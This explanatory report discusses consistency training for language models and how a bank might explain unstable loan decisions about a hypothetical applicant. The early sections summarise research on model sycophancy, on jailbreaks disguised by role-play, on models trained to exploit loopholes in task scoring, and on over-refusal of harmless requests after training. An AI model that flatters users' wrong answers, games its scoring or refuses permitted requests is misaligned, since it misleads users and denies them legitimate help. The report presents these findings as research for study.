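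In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) took a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and made a second version with a misleading addition, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" They trained the model to give the second version the same answer it had given the clean prompt. A variant trained the model to keep its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, for the altered prompt close to those for the clean one.

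The table shows how often models resisted a wrong suggestion, with their accuracy on unaltered questions in brackets.

| Model | Before | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% (81.4%) | 79.5% (82.3%) | 80.1% (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% (90.3%) | 89.2% (89.1%) | 86.7% (87.8%) |

The target answers have to be good. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell to 66.4%. A bank takes a similar risk when it trains a replacement model on the old one's outputs to reduce churn.

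The same method made Gemini better at refusing harmful requests disguised by role-play or other tricks. On one test, the share of these requests that succeeded fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. The share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on one set and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another. Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless requests to the training to help, but warn that models trained this way could learn to ignore too much.

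In lending, a model trained to disregard pleas in covering notes might also disregard a relevant fact there, such as "the late payment was your bank's mistake". The positive control should therefore put a relevant fact in the same place and style as the material the model has learned to ignore.

### New wordings and old errors

Consistency training is useful only if it works on wordings and cases that were not in the training data. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared several methods on four models. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from the particular combination of wording and example. A prompt that makes decisions more consistent for one applicant may therefore make them less consistent for another, so the bank can't solve the problem by finding one good prompt.

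Penalising a model during training for changing its answer when a prompt was reworded worked on data like the training data, but the gains did not carry over to the test data. Training on many wordings without this penalty raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce how much the answers to individual examples varied with the wording.

One reason may be that the different wordings produce conflicting changes to the model during training. For 57% of the model's trainable numbers, at least two wordings produced opposite changes, and ordinary averaging cancelled out about a fifth of the total change. Sadrieh's remedy averages only the changes that go in the majority direction. If three wordings produce changes of +3, +2 and −1, the ordinary average is 1.33, while the new method drops the −1 and gets 2.5. In models where all the numbers were trainable, this and a related method nearly halved the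 variation on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. To test whether such training has worked, a bank should keep some rewriting methods and some types of case out of the training data and measure flips on those.

A lower flip rate can also mean that the model now makes the same mistake every time. Suppose it wrongly refuses people with a certain kind of income in 80% of runs. If the bank trains it to repeat its most common answer, it may refuse them in nearly every run, and tests of repeatability will show an improvement.

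In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this by training faults into open models and then applying seven kinds of consistency training. One fault was sycophancy, in this case confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Depending on the method, consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs, and usually made it worse. It worked much better on models trained to exploit loopholes in how a task is scored, where the best methods reduced the fault in 80% of runs.

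They hypothesize that consistency training weakens faults that appear only under some wordings and strengthens those that appear under all of them. However, much of the improvement came from further training on the models' own outputs, without selecting for consistency. The seven methods included the two that Irpan and colleagues had used successfully against sycophancy. The results may differ because Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, which usually answered the clean questions correctly.

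The bank can tell whether training has made an error more common only by testing cases whose correct answers are independently known. Before training, it should collect such cases that its model sometimes gets wrong and run each one many times. It should then repeat the runs after training and check whether the wrong answer appears more often.

### Training the reasons

Researchers have also trained models to give consistent explanations. An inconsistent model might explain that sparrows can fly because all birds can, and then say that penguins can't. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) trained models on artificial examples whose explanations agreed across related questions. Consistency rose by a relative 10.0% on the four datasets used for training and 4.5% on seven others.

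Explanations that agree with one another may still be false, so later methods compare them with what the model does. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for a general rule about a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination, and separately had it respond to actual requests of that type. A panel of prompted language models then scored how well the rule and the response matched. Training can raise this score by changing the rules, the responses or both.

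To test the rules, another model read each one and wrote two new requests, one it predicted Llama would refuse and one it predicted Llama would answer. Before training, Llama refused only 36% of the requests it was supposed to refuse. After training on the rules alone, it refused 92%, and it still answered 99% of those it was supposed to answer.

Changing the responses instead made Llama safer but improved its explanations less. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 15% to 0.5%, while refusals of ordinary harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. On a separate set of borderline requests, the rules made another model's predictions worse. For a bank, training the reasons would make its letters describe its existing decisions more accurately, including any bad ones, whereas training the decisions would make it follow its stated policy more closely, so that policy needs to be right.

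In early attempts, Llama often ended up giving the rule "be safe" for everything. The equivalent in a refusal letter is "your application did not meet our lending criteria". This is true of everyone the bank refuses, and it has a sufficiency of 1 if nobody who fails the criteria gets a loan. But the test with two new cases exposes it as a stock reason, because nobody, including Ruth, can use it to predict which file the bank would refuse and which it would approve.

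Pres and colleagues reduced the problem by asking for specific conditions and adding other rewards. The training data also need cases on both sides of the rule. Another model, Qwen3-8B, complied with so many requests that it produced too few refusals to test its rules against. A lender that approves nearly everyone would have to add more applications that it ought to refuse.

Training can also reward step-by-step reasoning that lets a reader predict the model's answer to a changed question. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports that when the change was a planted cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, a score for detecting the cue's influence rose by about 35 points. With more general changes, predictions improved by only about 2 points. The training didn't help when the cue was against an answer instead of for one. It also doesn't stop a model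 from relying on a cue, because it only rewards reasoning that discloses the influence. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence that training models to give faithful explanations in one style also makes their explanations in other styles more faithful.

### Leaving less to the model

Parts of Ruth's application don't need a learned model at all. Like the word counts that language models got wrong, the dates, sums and limits in a loan file are better left to ordinary software. The bank could divide her case like this:

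| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Is the file complete, and is the loan within the permitted size and length? | Code |
| How many payments were late in the past two years? | Code, from the dated records |
| Would her debt repayments exceed 40% of her income? | Code |
| Does her note say why she paid late, and do her documents support it? | A language model or a person, with a fixed set of answers |
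| Is her new job secure enough for a four-year loan? | A person, or a model whose stability the bank has tested |

Suppose Ruth already pays £700 a month on other debts and the bank charges 10% a year. For a loan of size $P$ over $n$ months at a monthly interest rate $r$, the monthly payment is

$$m=\frac{Pr}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

The monthly payment on £10,000 over four years is £254. This would bring her total repayments to £954, or 38% of her £2,500 monthly income, which is within the limit. Over three years, the payment would be £323 and the total 41%, so the code would refuse the loan. A SHAP explanation that listed the four-year term as her main weakness might have led her to apply for the three-year loan instead.

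If the code refuses everyone above 40%, the explanation "your repayments would exceed 40% of your income" has a sufficiency of 1 and gives the reader a definite rule. The code still treats 39.9% and 40.1% differently, but anyone can see where the limit is and argue about it. If an applicant breaks several rules, the program should list them all. Otherwise, the reason in the letter depends on which rule the program checked first.

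A language model can supply facts for the code without making the decision. For example, the bank might have a rule to disregard one late payment if a payslip shows a change of job in the same month. The model would only have to say whether the payslip shows this, answering "yes", "no" or "unclear", and the code would send the file to a person if the answer was "unclear". A wrong answer can still change the outcome, but the bank can rerun and reword one narrow question and check the answer against the payslip.

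Code can be consistent but wrong, for example if it reads every annual income as a monthly one. The bank should test it with files whose results someone has worked out by hand, including some just below and just above each limit. A rule can also leave out a relevant difference, such as a large debt that ends next month. Testing whether the code follows the rule won't reveal this, so loan officers should also review a sample of files without seeing the program's result and note any relevant fact the program didn't use.

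For the remaining estimate of risk, the bank could use a model that people can read directly, such as a points table. For example, a table might give two points for a late payment, two if the applicant earns less than four times the loan, and one if the term is longer than three years, with refusal at five. Ruth gets all five points. The bank can explain the refusal by showing her this calculation, so it doesn't need SHAP to estimate the reasons. It can also use the table and the repayment limit to work out that it would lend her £9,000 over three years, which gives four points and repayments of just under 40%.

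Before switching, the bank should compare the table's accuracy on past loans with that of its current model, since a few coarse categories may miss useful information. A readable model can also change when the bank refits it, as Bensmail's logistic regressions did when she varied one setting. The bank therefore has to compare successive versions of a points table, as it would for a neural network.

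## What to tell the person affected

Suppose again that a language model processes Ruth's file 29 times. It refuses her a loan in 20 runs, including the official one, and refers her to a loan officer in nine. It gives her late payment as the main reason for 11 of the refusals and her income for the other nine. The bank has to decide what to write to her.

### Four possible responses

The bank could send Ruth the usual letter, giving the late payment as the reason. She would then expect the same result next time, and the bank knows she might not get it. The usual letter is suitable for someone whom the model refuses for the same reason in all 29 runs and under every harmless rewording.

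The bank could add that repeated runs gave different results. Ruth would then know she has grounds to ask the bank to reconsider. But the bank would also be admitting that it had two answers and gave her the worse one without any reason for choosing it. This disclosure works better when only the reasons vary, because the bank can then stand by the refusal and list both weaknesses.

Passing the file to a loan officer suits Ruth's case best, because the officer can ask her for facts that the model never had.

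Finally, the bank could withhold its decision. This makes sense if one document, such as a payslip from Ruth's new job, would probably settle the matter. Otherwise, it only makes her wait. In the United States, a lender has 30 days to notify an applicant once the application is complete, according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on credit notices.

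### Does human review help?

Review protects Ruth only if the officer doesn't simply follow whichever result the model happened to produce. Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested this during the 2022 admissions round at a selective American university (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026). They trained one model on the previous year's applicants and another on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, but for 73% of the 19,545 applicants, they disagreed about which tenth of the ranking the applicant belonged in. Admissions officers saw one model's score for each applicant, chosen at random, and didn't know which model it came from.

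Where the models disagreed, the university admitted 4.4% of applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. This difference could easily be due to chance ($p=0.21$), and it did not grow steadily as the two scores moved further apart. Among applicants with a top score from at least one model, who were much more likely to be admitted, showing officers the higher score slightly lowered the estimated chance of admission.

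This is good evidence against a large effect, but because the admission rate is low, even a small effect could matter to applicants. The data are compatible with an increase of about one percentage point, which would raise a 4.0% chance of admission by a quarter.

The experiment also doesn't show why the scores made so little difference. The officers may have largely ignored them, or used them but discounted small differences. They also had essays and recommendation letters, and no score admitted or rejected anyone automatically. A loan officer who sees only the model's input, with "refuse" at the top, is in a weaker position. Lee and colleagues cite research on sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores did lead judges to impose longer sentences, and warn against reading their own result as a general endorsement of human review.

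Ruth's bank can reduce the risk by having the officer decide before seeing the model's output. If officers need the score, the bank can repeat the admissions experiment on its own cases, showing officers one of two conflicting results at random and comparing their decisions. Officers would still disagree with one another, which that experiment didn't measure.

### A notice and its record

Suppose the officer reads Ruth's file without the model's results and refuses the loan. An honest notice might read:

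> We have decided not to lend you £10,000 over four years. Our main reasons are your late payment in March and your income, which is low for a loan of this size. We use a computer model to help assess applications. It gave different results when we ran your application more than once, so a loan officer read your file and made the decision without seeing those results. We can't promise that a higher income or a shorter loan would lead to approval, but you can ask us to look at a particular change. Our answer may change when we update our model or our lending rules. If the late payment is a mistake, or you would like to tell us why it happened, you can write to us and a different officer will review the decision.

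The notice leaves out the count of 20 refusals in 29 runs because Ruth could easily mistake it for a 69% chance that the refusal was right. The count belongs in the record, which the bank should be ready to show her or an auditor.

| Item | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Input | Her complete file and the full prompt, with a hash of each |
| Model | Name, dated version and numerical precision |
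| Set-up | Software version, type of chip, temperature 1, seeds 1 to 29 |
| Official run | Seed 1: refuse |
| Same file, 29 runs | 20 refusals, 9 referrals |
| Ten rewordings of her note, 29 runs each | Between 17 and 22 refusals |
| Main reason in the 20 refusals | Late payment 11, income 9 |
| Late payment removed, 29 runs | 3 refusals |
| Income raised to £35,000, 29 runs | 5 refusals |
| Review | Officer's name, date, decision and reasons; model's results hidden |
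| Notice | Full text and its hash |

The two tests with changed files matter most for the explanation because they show that the late payment and the income both affected the decision, whichever one the model cited.

For a conventional credit model, the bank would instead record how many retrained models refused her and how often each feature appeared among the main reasons in repeated SHAP runs. Hwang and colleagues recommend treating a single SHAP run as one draw from a distribution, so a record with only one list of reasons is incomplete.

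### The law in late 2026

None of the main American or EU rules on these decisions expressly requires a lender to tell Ruth that another run might have given her a better result. But some do require the lender to give reasons that are hard to give honestly without testing.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, entitle refused applicants to specific reasons. A lender can't merely tell Ruth that she failed its internal standards or didn't reach the required score. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. If a score falls in a "gray band" and a person then refuses the application, the notice must give reasons from both the scoring and the person's review. Ruth's notice would do so, since the officer and the model relied on the same two weaknesses.

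The rules also allow more than one correct list of reasons. The CFPB accepts a list of the factors on which an applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. It also accepts a list based on the average for all applicants. Suppose Ruth gets 10 points for her payment record and 15 for the length of the loan. If people who only just passed average 18 and 20, her payment record is the bigger weakness. If all applicants average 22 and 30, the length of the loan is the bigger weakness. A lender could use either method without mentioning the other.

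American guidance once came closer to requiring a test. In a footnote to *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy. The CFPB withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, but its Federal Register notice (2025) described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The Act, Regulation B and the official commentary still require accurate reasons. Regulation B changed in July 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes.

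In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

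The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the system is unstable, an accurate explanation has to include how often each result occurs. Ruth's bank would have to write that removing the late payment cut refusals from 20 of 29 runs to three. The ruling doesn't mention repeated runs or expressly require them. A lawyer could argue that random sampling is part of the procedure "actually applied" and that the bank must disclose it, but the ruling doesn't settle that.

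This right mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so a genuine review could take Ruth's case outside it, though a token review might not. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR as still under negotiation.

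Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the nearest thing to a consistency requirement. It requires high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to be accurate and robust to an appropriate degree and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. But a model whose accuracy stays at 80% could arguably satisfy the wording on accuracy even if its decisions about individuals vary between runs. Article 15 also gives applicants no right to see test results. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect in July moved the date Article 15 applies to credit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

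Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain harmful decisions, and of the main elements of the decision. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus postpones sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until those rules apply. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

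### Is an arbitrary refusal wrong?

A bank could obey all these rules and still treat Ruth badly. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not in itself a moral wrong, except in special circumstances. They are concerned about many organisations using the same algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data, because this can shut a person out of a wide range of opportunities for no good reason.

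Suppose Ruth applies to five banks, each of which has a 50% chance of refusing her. If the banks decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is about 3%. If they all use the same fixed model, it is 50%. The expected number of refusals is the same either way, but the shared model makes her 16 times as likely to get no loan.

Making decisions repeatable has a drawback when many lenders use the same model: a person unlucky enough to be rejected by one will be rejected by all of them. Creel and Hellman suggest adding randomness so that the same people aren't rejected everywhere.

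Shomik Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson developed the case for lotteries in 2024, arguing that when a model helps to share out something scarce, always choosing the highest scorers ignores how uncertain the scores are. A lottery gives people with weaker but real claims some chance. Some funders already do something similar. The British Academy, for example, has awarded small research grants by drawing lots among applications that its reviewers judged good enough.

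An open lottery has published odds, and the people who lose know that they lost a draw. Ruth's bank might say that it already runs a lottery, since nine of her 29 runs led to a referral, but Ruth would read that her late payment was the reason. She might then spend two years repairing her record because of a partly random result. Her odds could also depend on how she worded her covering note, which would be unfair in a lottery.

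Even if Creel and Hellman are right that one arbitrary refusal doesn't wrong Ruth, the bank still misleads her when it sends the usual letter, which presents the refusal as though her record had determined it.

An open lottery is harder to defend for loans than for grants. A bank may have enough money for every borderline applicant, and a loan that Ruth can't repay would harm her as well as the bank. An American lender would still have to give Ruth specific reasons if it refused her, presumably including both the draw and the weaknesses that put her in it.

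In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen object to post-hoc explanations even when decisions are stable. They call such explanations insincere because each offers a plausible reason for a decision with no guarantee that it was the actual reason. Nicholson Price, reviewing the paper for Jotwell, an online law journal, describes three consequences. People can't rely on the explanation to decide what to change. They may lose trust when they compare letters and find that the organisation seems to have used different rules. And nobody can use the explanation to check whether the real rule was racist or sexist.

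The criticism applies well to LIME, because LIME explains a simplified copy of the model. It is less convincing against a counterfactual explanation that the bank has checked by running the changed file through the model, because such an explanation describes what the model does. Exact SHAP values also describe the model's own calculation, but they don't tell Ruth what to change.

Babic and Cohen recommend models that people can understand directly where procedural justice is at stake, and accept opaque ones where performance matters more, as in some medical uses. A readable model would remove the gap between the stated reason and the actual one, but the reason would still be arbitrary if an equally good points table would have approved Ruth. If the bank had the test results on file and still sent her the usual letter, that would be the more serious insincerity.

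### Keeping later decisions in line

Ruth's notice also creates expectations about the bank's later decisions. Dix and colleagues propose four ways to handle a conflict between a new decision and an old explanation, though they report no experiments on how well these work:

- **Highlight it.** The bank checks each new decision against its saved explanations and tells the applicant if they seem to conflict.
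- **Explain it.** The bank looks for past borrowers whose files lie between the two cases and whose records justify the different result.
- **Constrain the model.** The bank adds artificial training examples close to Ruth's file, labelled to agree with her explanation, so that the next model is more likely to follow it.
- **Ensure consistency.** The bank turns the explanation into a rule and applies it to similar applicants instead of running the model.

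To keep decisions consistent, the bank would save a rule such as "refuse if the applicant has a recent late payment and earns less than £32,000", together with the range of files it covers. The software then checks whether each new file falls within a saved range. If so, the applicant gets that rule's result and explanation. If not, the model decides, and the bank saves a new rule based on the model's explanation. Ruth's neighbour, who has the same late payment and earns £10 more, would then get the same refusal for the same reason.

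This raises the sufficiency of an explanation to 1 within its range, but it makes decisions depend on the order in which people apply. If Ruth's refusal came from a nearly even split, everyone like her would also be refused, and the bank's records would look perfectly consistent. The bank should save rules only from decisions that passed its stability tests or that an officer has reviewed. It also needs a way to settle cases where two ranges overlap and their rules conflict.

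Someone must also decide which files count as similar. Dix and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the features that mattered most in the explanation. If $w_f$ is the importance of feature $f$, the distance between files $X$ and $Y$ is

$$d(X,Y)=\sum_f w_f\,(X_f-Y_f)^2$$

If the explanation changes between runs, this distance changes too. Suppose two applicants differ only in income, by 0.1 on a rescaled measure, and the rule covers files up to a distance of 0.003. If one SHAP run gives income a weight of 0.6, the distance is 0.006 and the rule doesn't apply. If another run gives it a weight of 0.1, the distance is 0.001 and the rule applies. The bank should average its SHAP runs before using them to set the range.

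Saved rules can be kept after a model update if none of the new training records is close to the cases they cover. If the new records give the bank good reason to change a rule, keeping the old one would preserve a mistake. The bank could then write in its next letter to Ruth: "Last year we told you that your late payment counted against you. We have since changed how we assess late payments, and a single one now matters much less."
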